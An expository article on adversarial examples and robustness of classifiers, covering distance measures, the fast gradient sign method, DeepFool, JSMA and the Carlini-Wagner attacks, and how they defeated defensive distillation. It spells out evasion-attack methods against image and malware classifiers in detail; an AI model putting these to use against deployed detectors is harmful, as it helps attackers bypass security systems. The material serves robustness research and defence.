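# Adversarial Examples and the Definition of a Robust Function

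## What is an adversarial example, and when is a function called robust?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the usual example, a program labels a photograph correctly, then gives it a different label, often with high confidence, after someone changes the brightness of its pixels by amounts too small to see. Researchers call a function robust when such changes do not alter its output. This definition is enough for many purposes, but theorists who tried to make it exact arrived at several conflicting versions, and a theorem about the limits of robustness can hold under one version and fail under another. All the versions are based on one simple condition, which requires only a classifier and a way to measure distance.

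### Classifiers, images and distances

A classifier is a function h that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph 32 pixels high and 32 wide has three colour values for each of its 1,024 pixels, so it is a point x in a space of 3,072 dimensions, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, so adjacent levels differ by 1/255, or about 0.004.

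A neural network classifier computes one score, called a logit, for each label. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The classifier's answer, h(x), is the label with the largest number. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship become roughly 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so h(x) changes exactly where another logit overtakes the largest one. These points form the decision boundary.

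The true label of x is the label that an ideal function c would give it. Nobody knows c in full, so people measure accuracy against a collection of labeled inputs.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three widely used ways to measure the distance between a changed input x' and the original x, and they built an attack for each. L0 distance is the number of coordinates that differ (for colour images they count pixels instead). L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change. L∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the distance used. Turning one colour value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 under all three. Raising all 3,072 values in an image by one grey level gives an L0 distance of 3,072, an L2 distance of about 0.22 and an L∞ distance of about 0.004. Most viewers would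 notice neither change at a glance. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which distance is best, since none perfectly measures what people see as similar.

Given a distance, the ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Spammers were making adversarial examples before anyone used the name. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its participants, dates the first research to 2004. That year, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Classification* that data-mining methods assume the data doesn't depend on what the data miner does, whereas spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter. A year later, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek studied spammers who insert or append words typical of legitimate email. A linear filter adds up one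 weight per word, so a spammer can evade it efficiently by starting with the words that carry the largest weights. This way, the spammer changes few words and the message stays readable.

Nonlinear classifiers can also be evaded, though for some years researchers hoped they would be safer. In a 2013 paper quoted by Biggio and Roli, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Only 0.025 per cent of the files evaded it under their most aggressive attack, and they attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity. But they had used an attack suited to linear classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which Šrndić and Laskov co-wrote, then showed that a better attack could evade nonlinear classifiers. That work dates from 2013, although the online copy has a later date.

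Biggio and colleagues' method uses the gradient, the direction in which a function changes fastest. A malware detector computes a score g(x) and reports malware when the score is not below zero. The attacker repeatedly moves x a small step in the direction that lowers g, and moves it back whenever it is more than a fixed distance from the original file. In the PDF experiment the inputs were counts of keywords, and the attacker could only add keywords, because removing them risks corrupting the file. A linear support vector machine, a type of classifier, almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. A nonlinear one took more additions to evade. The neural networks looked much harder to evade at first, because their score was nearly flat far from the boundary and the gradient gave the attacker no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a second term that moved the file towards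 known legitimate ones, evasion became considerably easier.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) independently found the same phenomenon in image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter a network's answer. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what networks had learned, and expected visible changes to the object or its background. But the changes were almost invisible. Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs "adversarial examples" and reported finding one for every sample they tried, in every network they studied. In one set of illustrations, a network labels all the altered photographs "ostrich".

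These two lines of work differ in how they ensure that the classifier's new answer is a mistake. In the malware work, the attacker may only add content, so that the altered file still runs as malware. Images have no such rule, so Szegedy and colleagues rely on the change being too small to see, since such a change does not normally alter what the picture shows. Most later definitions rest on the same assumption, whether or not they state it.

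### The basic definition

With a classifier and a distance in hand, the condition is short:

h is robust at x with radius ε if h(x') = h(x) for every x' in the ball of radius ε around x.

To be robust at x, h must give the same label to every point in the ball. If a million altered copies of a photograph keep their label but one other point in the ball gets a different one, h is not robust at x. The condition must also specify a distance and a radius. A network can be robust at a given picture for L∞ changes of one grey level but not three, or robust at some L∞ radius but not when an attacker may repaint ten pixels.

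One can also turn the condition round and look for the radius at which it breaks. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, defines the local robust radius of h at x as the smallest distance to a change of answer:

ρ(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : h(x + δ) ≠ h(x) }.

Here δ is the perturbation, the change added to x, and "inf" (infimum) is the limiting smallest value. The classifier is robust at x for every radius below ρ(x). The two early attacks correspond to these two formulations. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, which estimates ρ(x). Biggio and colleagues fixed a maximum distance and pushed the score as far as they could within it, which tests the condition at one radius. Neither search is exact for a neural network. Any adversarial example found proves that ρ(x) is no larger than that example's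 distance from x, but a closer one may exist.

Both quantities concern a single input, so describing the classifier as a whole requires an average over inputs. One common choice is to average the distance, as Szegedy and colleagues did. On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, fooling their smaller sigmoid network took an average root-mean-square distortion of 0.058 per pixel, equivalent to an L2 distance of about 1.6. The other common choice is adversarial risk, the probability that a randomly drawn input can be attacked successfully within a fixed radius ε. Two classifiers can have the same average distance but different adversarial risks. Suppose one has ρ(x) = 0.02 at every test image, and another has 0.001 at half of them and 0.039 at the rest. The average distance is 0.02 for both, but at ε = 0.01 the first is robust on all the images and the second on only half.

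Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that h classifies correctly everywhere in the ball around them, so it depends on the true label. Robust risk, in Zhao's terms, is the probability that h misclassifies some point in the ball around an input drawn from the distribution. It is the sum of the probability that h misclassifies the original input and the probability that h classifies that input correctly but changes its answer somewhere in the ball. Only the second part concerns robustness in the sense of the basic definition, which compares h with itself and does not involve c.

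Because of this omission, a useless function can be robust. Suppose h labels every picture "cat". Then h(x') = h(x) for all x and x', so h is robust at every input with any radius. Conversely, if h is robust at every possible picture with some fixed radius ε > 0, then h is constant, because any picture can be blended into any other in steps shorter than ε, and the label cannot change at any step. (With 8-bit images, the argument needs ε to be at least one grey level.) A useful classifier must therefore fail the condition somewhere, so people ask for robustness only at inputs that resemble the data.

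Real measurements show milder versions of the problem. Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on MNIST with increasing weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. The average distortion needed to fool them rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then to 0.14, while the error on ordinary test digits rose from 7.4 to 9.4 and then to 20 per cent. By the basic definition, the classifier with the highest test error is the most robust. Much of the later argument about robustness starts from this problem and concerns what the answer on x' should be compared with, whether a classifier can be too insensitive, and how much accuracy is lost by making it robust.

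### What an attacker wants and what an attacker can see

An untargeted attack succeeds if the function gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong label chosen in advance, as in the ostrich pictures. The two are the same when there are only two labels. An untargeted attack never needs a larger change than a targeted one, and with a thousand labels it may need a much smaller one, because the nearest point with a wrong label may be much closer than the nearest point labeled "ostrich". Biggio and Roli prefer the terms error-generic and error-specific, because in computer security a "targeted" attack already meant one aimed at a particular user or set of samples.

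Attackers also differ in their access to the model. In a white-box attack, which Carlini and Wagner assume, they know everything, including the trained weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, they can only send queries and read the replies, which may be labels alone or include scores. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something, such as what task the system performs or that its inputs are pixels. Early spam research had already covered both kinds of access. Dalvi and colleagues assumed a spammer with perfect knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, considered that unrealistic and gave efficient algorithms for reverse engineering a linear classifier.

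Between these extremes, an attacker can train a substitute model and attack that instead. Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker just 100 files, labelled by the detector under attack, and evasion was only slightly less likely than with full knowledge. This works because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool one sigmoid network, and a second, smaller one misclassified 20.3 per cent of them. The second network made no errors on the unaltered digits, and larger random noise caused none.

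The definition of robustness does not depend on an attacker's access to h. An adversarial example in the ball counts against h whether or not anybody can find it. Hiding a system's weights may well make it harder to attack, but it does not make h more robust.

### The linear case

For one kind of classifier the smallest distance has an exact formula. Let there be two labels, and let h(x) be the sign of w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one per coordinate, and b is a constant. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no coordinate may move by more than ε, the greatest possible change comes from moving every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that hurts, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the L1 norm of w, written ‖w‖₁. The score reaches zero when this product equals its original size, so

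L∞ distance to a change of answer = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁.

For L2 distance the best direction is along w itself, and the same reasoning gives

L2 distance to a change of answer = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂,

where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. (Strictly, the answer changes just beyond this distance if a score of exactly zero keeps the old label, and both formulas ignore the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1.) Multiplying w and b by ten makes every score ten times larger and leaves both distances where they were. A large score by itself is therefore no sign of safety.

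If the function's 3,072 weights are each 0.01 or −0.01 and it gives the same 32-by-32 colour photograph a score of 0.5, then ‖w‖₁ is 30.72 and the L∞ distance is 0.5/30.72, about 0.016, or 4 grey levels out of 255. The Euclidean length of w is about 0.55, so the L2 distance is about 0.90, slightly less than the length of a change that moves one colour value from 0 to 1. Because the weights all have the same size, the same perturbation achieves both distances. If its signs were random, it would typically move the score by only about 0.009, far less than the 0.5 needed. An attacker who wants to change few values, as the spammers did with words, has to alter at least 50 of the 3,072, because no value can move by more than 1 and so each can change the score by at most 0.01.

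Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that in high dimensions many tiny changes add up to a large one. If w has n entries of average size m, an L∞ change of ε can shift the score by εmn, which grows with n even though the limit on each coordinate stays fixed. With 12,288 weights of the same size, as for a picture twice as high and twice as wide, a change of about one grey level per coordinate is enough to flip the sign of a score of 0.5. The argument assumes that the score grows more slowly than n. If the score grew in proportion to n, flipping its sign would take the same change per coordinate in a larger picture as in a smaller one.

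### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no single list of weights that plays the part of w. Near a given input, though, a smooth function behaves approximately like a linear one, and its gradient supplies the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the linear calculation to J, the loss that training is meant to reduce, which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. With the network's parameters written θ, their perturbation is

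δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, then moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. It needs one gradient, which the ordinary training machinery already computes. Carlini and Wagner write the targeted form, which instead moves every value in the direction that lowers the loss for the label the attacker wants.

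For logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, the method is exact, so no L∞ change of the same size does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6 per cent on ordinary digits and 99 per cent on digits attacked with ε = 0.25. Changing pixels by a quarter of their range would be a lot in a photograph, but these digits are almost entirely ink and blank paper, and people still read them easily. At the same ε, a maxout network, a deep model trained on all ten digits, misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images with average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues also show a network changing its answer on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

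Their main evidence that deep networks are, in effect, too linear was that such a crude attack works on them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the gradient can point towards an adversarial example even where the network does not behave linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly by tracing how a network's output changes along a line from the original image. It reports that the original and altered images do not lie in the same linear region, and that the network is markedly more nonlinear in the attack's direction than in a random one.

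The method does not necessarily lead to the nearest adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner stress that it was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation. If it finds an adversarial example, the distance to that example is an upper bound on ρ(x), though possibly a loose one. If it fails, other points in the ball may still change the function's answer.

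## How do the Carlini and Wagner attacks find the smallest change that fools a network?

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by the same amount, so the adversarial examples it finds are often further from the original image than they need to be. Carlini and Wagner wanted the nearest one. Given an image x with n pixel values and a target label t, they look for the perturbation δ that solves this problem:

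minimise D(x, x + δ)

subject to h(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i from 1 to n.

D is the L0, L2 or L∞ distance, and the last condition ensures that the result is still a valid image. Carlini and Wagner consider only targeted attacks, because an attacker who can solve the problem for every wrong label can also solve the untargeted version by keeping the result closest to the original image.

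The condition h(x + δ) = t makes the problem hard. Gradient descent, the standard tool for minimising a function of many variables, measures how the function responds to a tiny change in each variable and then takes a small step in a direction that lowers it. But a label stays constant almost everywhere and jumps at the decision boundary, so an attacker who checks only whether the label is t can't tell whether a step has brought the image closer to being classified as t.

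### L-BFGS, DeepFool and JSMA

Szegedy and colleagues got round this by replacing the condition with a penalty. They minimised the sum of the network's loss for the target label t and c times the length of the perturbation, trying different values of the constant c to find a close image that the network labels t. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the target. They used a version of the L-BFGS algorithm that keeps each variable within fixed bounds. The method would be exact if the loss were convex, or bowl-shaped, but a neural network's loss generally isn't, so the answer is an approximation. The search was also slow, and Goodfellow and colleagues considered that it took too much computation to run repeatedly during training.

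*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts from the distance formula for linear classifiers. At the current image, it replaces the network with its linear approximation, which has a flat boundary between the current label and each of the others. The distance to each boundary is the difference between the two labels' scores divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. DeepFool moves the image straight to the nearest boundary and repeats the process until the network's label changes. It then enlarges the perturbation by 2 per cent to make sure the image crosses the boundary. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, the average perturbation was 0.20 times the length of the image, compared with 0.25 for L-BFGS and 1.0 for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took 0.11 seconds per digit, and L-BFGS took more than 4. DeepFool doesn't necessarily find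 the nearest adversarial example, and it is untargeted because it moves towards whichever boundary is closest.

For L0 distance, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). The attack estimates how much changing each pixel would raise the target label's output and lower the combined output of the other labels. It picks the pair of pixels with the largest product of these two effects, turns both fully on, and repeats until the network gives the target label or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit. It uses pairs because very few single pixels have both effects, whereas in a pair one pixel can make up for a small flaw in the other. On MNIST the attack reached its target in 97.10 per cent of attempts and changed 4.02 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784.

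### Turning the condition into a penalty

Carlini and Wagner also use a penalty, but a different one. They choose a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the network's answer is t (ignoring ties), and then minimise

D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ).

The constant c, which is positive, sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance. They compared seven candidates for f and based their attacks on the best of them, with one small addition:

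f(x') = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x')ᵢ − Z(x')ₜ, −κ ).

Z(x')ᵢ is the logit of label i. The expression before the last comma is the highest logit among the other labels minus the target's logit. Suppose cat, dog and ship have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the target is ship. The difference is 2. If a perturbation changes the logits to 1.0, 0.8 and 1.1, the difference is −0.1 and the network outputs "ship".

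The added term κ is a confidence margin of zero or more, and the outer maximum keeps f from falling below −κ. With κ = 0, which Carlini and Wagner use in their main experiments, f stops falling once the target's logit equals the highest of the others, so changing the image further would add distance without lowering f. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until the target's logit is at least 5 above every other. The network then misclassifies the image with more confidence, but the image is usually further from the original.

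### A linear example

A classifier with two labels shows how the penalty works. Suppose the gap between the logits is a linear function of the image, with a weight vector of length 5, and the gap at x is 2. The gap closes fastest when the image moves in the direction opposite to the weight vector, where a move of length d lowers the gap by 5d. The decision boundary is therefore 2/5 = 0.4 away, which agrees with the L2 formula for linear classifiers.

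For L2 distance, Carlini and Wagner use the squared length of the perturbation. With κ = 0, the attack minimises

d² + c · max(2 − 5d, 0).

While d is below 0.4, the slope of this expression is 2d − 5c, which is negative until d reaches 2.5c. Beyond 0.4 the penalty is zero and only d² is left, which rises. The minimum is therefore at

d = min(2.5c, 0.4).

If c is 0.08, the search stops at d = 0.2, where the gap is still 1 and the label has not changed. The attack succeeds only when c is at least 0.16. The search then stops at d = 0.4, the true minimum, however large c becomes. The logits are equal at exactly 0.4, so the attacker has to go slightly further to change the label. A margin of κ moves the final stopping point to (2 + κ)/5.

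Cross-entropy behaves differently. For two labels it equals log(1 + e^gap), which never reaches zero, so a heavier penalty always moves the image further.

| c | d with the logit objective | d with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.20 (fails) | 0.15 (fails) |
| 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.27 (fails) |
| 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 3.2 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

With cross-entropy loss, only one value of c gives the right distance, and overestimating c tenfold makes the perturbation twice as long as necessary.

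In a real network, the logit objective does work less well when c is large. When Carlini and Wagner varied c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the distances grew. Their explanation is that, when c is large, the first steps of gradient descent go wherever f falls fastest, regardless of distance, and the search then settles on a poor solution. They therefore look for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. The resulting distance was within 5 per cent of the distance from the best c in 70 per cent of cases, and within 30 per cent in 98 per cent of cases.

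### Why the penalty uses logits

Carlini and Wagner tested the seven candidates on 1,000 random instances, and the worst produced roughly three times the average distortion of the best. With random target labels and the setup that Carlini and Wagner later adopted, three candidates that used the softmax probabilities directly found an adversarial example in only 44 to 55 per cent of cases, whereas the logit objective always found one.

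Probabilities are hard to optimize when a network is confident because softmax is almost flat there. With two labels, the target's probability is p = 1/(1 + e^gap), where the gap is the other label's logit minus the target's. A small change in the gap changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is about 0.1 at a gap of 2 but less than a millionth at a gap of 14. Gradient descent then has almost no slope to follow, even though changing the pixels still affects the gap as strongly.

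Carlini and Wagner checked this on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, so the target's probability followed an S-shaped curve. They report that the average gradient of a probability-based objective was 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, about half a million times larger. The attacker therefore needs a very large c to start changing the image, and this c is far too large once the image nears the boundary.

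Carlini and Wagner give the same explanation for the weakness of cross-entropy, but it fits less well because the logarithm cancels the flatness. The slope of −log p with respect to the gap is 1 − p, which is close to 1 when the target is very unlikely. The overshoot in the table above is a more plausible cause, and its effect was mild. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, with an average distortion about a quarter higher than the logit objective's. In Carlini and Wagner's figures, it does much better than the objectives based on raw probabilities, although they call it the worst performer.

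### Keeping the pixels valid

Every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. The simplest way to ensure this is to clip the values to that range after each step, but many optimisers carry momentum over from earlier steps, and clipping changes the image without adjusting that momentum. Another option is to leave the values unconstrained and clip them only inside f. A pixel can then drift far above 1, where small changes to it have no effect on f, so the gradient of f does not push it back towards the valid range.

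Carlini and Wagner prefer to change the variables. They introduce a new number uᵢ for each pixel value and set

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ (tanh(uᵢ) + 1).

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value stays between 0 and 1 whatever the value of u. A u of 0 gives mid-grey, 1 gives 0.88 and 3 gives 0.998. Pure black and pure white would need an infinite u, so Carlini and Wagner stretch the scale very slightly. With the logit objective, the choice of method for keeping pixels in range made little difference. In the test with random targets, clipping pixel values after each step gave an average distortion about 2 per cent lower than the change of variables, and clipping them inside f gave one about 18 per cent higher.

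### Running the search

For each image and target, Carlini and Wagner run 20 rounds of binary search over c. Each round has 10,000 steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions, but more slowly. In 92 per cent of cases, Adam came within 5 per cent of its final result in the first 1,000 steps, so most of the 10,000 steps are a precaution.

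Gradient descent can still get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. To make this less likely, Carlini and Wagner start it from several random points near the original image x. They draw these points from the ball around x whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, because an adversarial example outside that ball would be no improvement.

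The last step is to round the pixel values, which the optimiser treats as continuous, to the 256 levels of an 8-bit image. Rounding can undo a very small perturbation. Most earlier researchers ignored this, and it rarely matters with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.1, which moves each value by about 25 levels. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations are much smaller. Their average L2 distance on CIFAR-10 is 0.33, which is about 1.5 levels per value when spread over 3,072 values, so a rounding error of up to half a level is significant. When rounding spoils an example, they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time to a neighbouring level. This repair never failed, and all their reported successes are for rounded images.

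### The L0 attack

L0 distance counts how many pixels have changed, regardless of how much each one changed, so it has no useful gradient for gradient descent to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore use their L2 attack to find which pixels can be left unchanged.

For the L0 attack, Carlini and Wagner first run the L2 attack with every pixel allowed to change. They multiply each pixel's change by the gradient of f at the adversarial example, which estimates how much that pixel contributed to lowering f. They restore the original value of the pixel that contributed least, freeze it, and run the L2 attack again on the rest. They repeat this until the L2 attack fails, then return the last successful adversarial example. Choosing the pixel with the smallest change, without using the gradient, is simpler but gave L0 distances 1.5 times as large.

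The procedure ends with a set of pixels it can't reduce further, but a different, smaller set may exist because the procedure never unfreezes a pixel. JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with no changed pixels and adding them, always at full strength. The shrinking method instead lets the L2 attack readjust all the remaining pixels after each removal. To save time, each run of the L2 attack starts from the previous solution. The constant c starts at about 0.0001 and doubles until the L2 attack succeeds.

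### The L∞ attack

L∞ distance has a gradient almost everywhere, but the gradient is nonzero only for the pixel value with the largest change. Suppose one value has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49. The distance term reduces the first but does not restrain the second, so the next step may leave them at 0.49 and 0.50. The following step can reverse them again, and the search oscillates without making progress.

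Carlini and Wagner replace the L∞ distance with a penalty on every change that exceeds a threshold τ. At each stage they minimise

c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(δᵢ − τ, 0),

where δᵢ stands for the size of the change to value i. All the large changes now count at once, and changes below τ cost nothing. The threshold starts at 1. If the solution keeps every change below τ, they multiply τ by 0.9 and continue from that solution, and otherwise they stop. It takes about 17 reductions to get from 1 down to their average result on MNIST, and about 41 on CIFAR-10.

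### Results on ordinary networks

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, using networks with accuracies of 99.5 and 80 per cent respectively. The best CIFAR-10 networks of the time reached about 95 per cent; theirs was less accurate because they copied the design used in the defence they wanted to test. For ImageNet, they attacked 1,000 images that Inception v3, a large pre-trained network, classified correctly. They report results for a random target label, the easiest target and the hardest.

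Their attacks succeeded on every image in all three datasets. These are the average distances for random targets on the two smaller datasets, with the success rate where it was below 100 per cent:

| Attack | Distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New L0 attack | L0 | 16 | 13 |
| JSMA using logits | L0 | 56 | 58 |
| JSMA using probabilities | L0 | 45 | 110 |
| New L2 attack | L2 | 1.76 | 0.33 |
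| New L∞ attack | L∞ | 0.16 | 0.013 |
| Fast gradient sign | L∞ | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) |
| Fast gradient sign in small repeated steps | L∞ | 0.19 | 0.014 |

An L2 distance of 1.76 is about the same as changing three pixels from black to white. DeepFool is missing from the table because it can't target a chosen label. For the easiest target, where the comparison is fair, the new attack's average L2 distance was 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool.

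The improvement was much smaller for L∞ distance. Repeated small gradient sign steps also succeeded every time, at only slightly larger distances, and for the easiest target on CIFAR-10 they found a smaller distance than the new attack did (0.0078 against 0.0092). This seems to conflict with the claim in the paper's abstract that the new attacks are never worse than earlier ones.

On ImageNet, the L2 attack's average distance was 0.96 for random targets. For untargeted attacks it was 0.32, about a third of DeepFool's 0.91. The L0 attack changed 410 pixels on average for a random target, less than half a per cent of the image, and 5,200 for the hardest of the sampled targets. JSMA couldn't run because comparing every pair of the 268,203 colour values takes about 2³⁶ operations per step. The L∞ attack's average distance ranged from 0.004 for untargeted attacks to 0.01 for the hardest targets,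 or one to three grey levels, but the fast gradient sign method also averaged 0.004 for untargeted attacks.

In another experiment, Carlini and Wagner started from a black image and looked for the smallest change that would make the MNIST network classify it as each digit. Papernot and colleagues had tried this with JSMA, and a person could clearly recognise the digit in their results for 0, 2, 3 and 5. Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks found smaller changes that produced each label, and none of the resulting images looked like the digit.

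The L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, although no attack took longer than a few minutes per image.

### Defensive distillation

The defence that Carlini and Wagner set out to test was defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, had presented with impressive results. Distillation was originally a way of compressing a network, in which a small network learns to imitate the probabilities produced by a large one. In the defensive version both networks have the same size. The method depends on a softmax with a temperature T:

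probability of label i = e^(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(Zⱼ/T).

A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. At T = 100, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of almost exactly a third each. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, records the probabilities it gives for each training image, and trains a second network on those probabilities at the same temperature. The defender then deploys the second network with T set back to 1.

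Papernot and colleagues gave two reasons why this might help. First, the recorded probabilities contain information that a single label leaves out, for example that a badly written 7 looks somewhat like a 1, so a network trained on them should fit individual images less tightly. Second, they showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to each pixel. They expected the weights to keep this smoothness after the temperature went back to 1, but said that this needed further analysis.

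Papernot and colleagues attacked 100 images from each dataset with JSMA, trying all nine wrong labels for each image. With the defence at T = 100, the success rate fell from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent on MNIST, or 4 attempts out of 900, and from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The defence also raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908, out of 10,000. They took the tiny gradients as evidence of a smoother network, and argued that the defence would not start an arms race, since it was unclear how an attacker could use knowledge of it. They acknowledged that other kinds of attack might still work. The following year, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also cut the success rate of the fast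 gradient sign method on MNIST at ε = 0.3, from 88.03 per cent to below 1.5.

### Why the earlier attacks failed

In a short note, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) traced these results to the size of the logits. The argument about sensitivity assumes that the logits stay fixed as the temperature rises, but they grow, because training pushes the probability of the correct label towards 1 at whatever temperature is in use. If the softmax divides the logits by 100, the network learns logits about 100 times larger. The defender then sets the temperature back to 1, and the larger logits go into the softmax undivided. On MNIST, the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

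Multiplying all the logits in the linear example by 100 raises the gap to 200 and the length of the weight vector to 500, so the boundary is still 200/500 = 0.4 away. But the target's probability falls to about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the probability also becomes zero, so an attacker who relies on it can't tell which way to change the input.

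L-BFGS and DeepFool fail on distilled networks for this reason, as does the version of JSMA that uses probabilities, which Papernot and colleagues used in their tests. The version that uses logits fails instead because it treats changes in all logits as equally important, even when a label is so unlikely that the change has no effect on the answer. This flaw does more harm when the logits are larger. Because of it, if altering a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 but also raise the least likely label's logit by 15, the attack leaves the pixel alone.

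In the short note, Carlini and Wagner got JSMA to work on distilled networks with small changes. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, which restored the gradients, and made two minor changes to how the attack selects pixels. It then reached its target on 96.4 per cent of attempts against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an undefended network, the same attack succeeded only 86 per cent of the time and needed 45 pixels, but the comparison is not quite even because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. Dividing by T also makes L-BFGS work, but it does not help the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why.

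### The new attacks on distilled networks

The logit objective works without modification because it doesn't use the softmax, and adjusting c compensates for any change in the scale of the logits. In the enlarged linear example, the smallest c at which the attack succeeds falls from 0.16 to 0.0016, and the attack still stops at a distance of 0.4.

When Carlini and Wagner ran all three attacks on networks distilled at T = 100, each one again succeeded on every image. The averages for random targets were:

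| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This is a little too dismissive of the CIFAR-10 results, where distillation raised the L2 and L∞ distances by about 80 per cent. But an L2 distance of 0.60 still amounts to less than three grey levels per colour value, so the changes needed to fool the network were still invisible. The defence gave far less protection than an attack success rate of 5 per cent had suggested.

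They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate dropped quickly as the temperature rose, just as Papernot and colleagues had found. But the average distance found by the new L2 attack had almost no relation to temperature, with a correlation of −0.05, so raising the temperature had not moved the adversarial examples further away. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, accordingly notes that defensive distillation can be seen as gradient masking, which means a defence that leaves an attacker without useful gradients. It adds that Papernot and colleagues later extended the method to deal with its numerical instabilities.

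### The transfer test

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. Because adversarial examples often transfer, an attacker can build them on an undefended network and try them on the defended one. The two networks' boundaries lie in slightly different places, so an example that only just crosses the first may not cross the second. A larger margin κ makes this less likely by pushing the example further past the first boundary. At κ = 20, the first network assigns the target label a probability at least e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times that of any other label.

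Carlini and Wagner first trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and attacked one of them using different values of the margin κ. The share of examples that also fooled the other network rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off at nearly 100 per cent. When the second network was distilled, the share still reached 100 per cent, but only at κ = 40.

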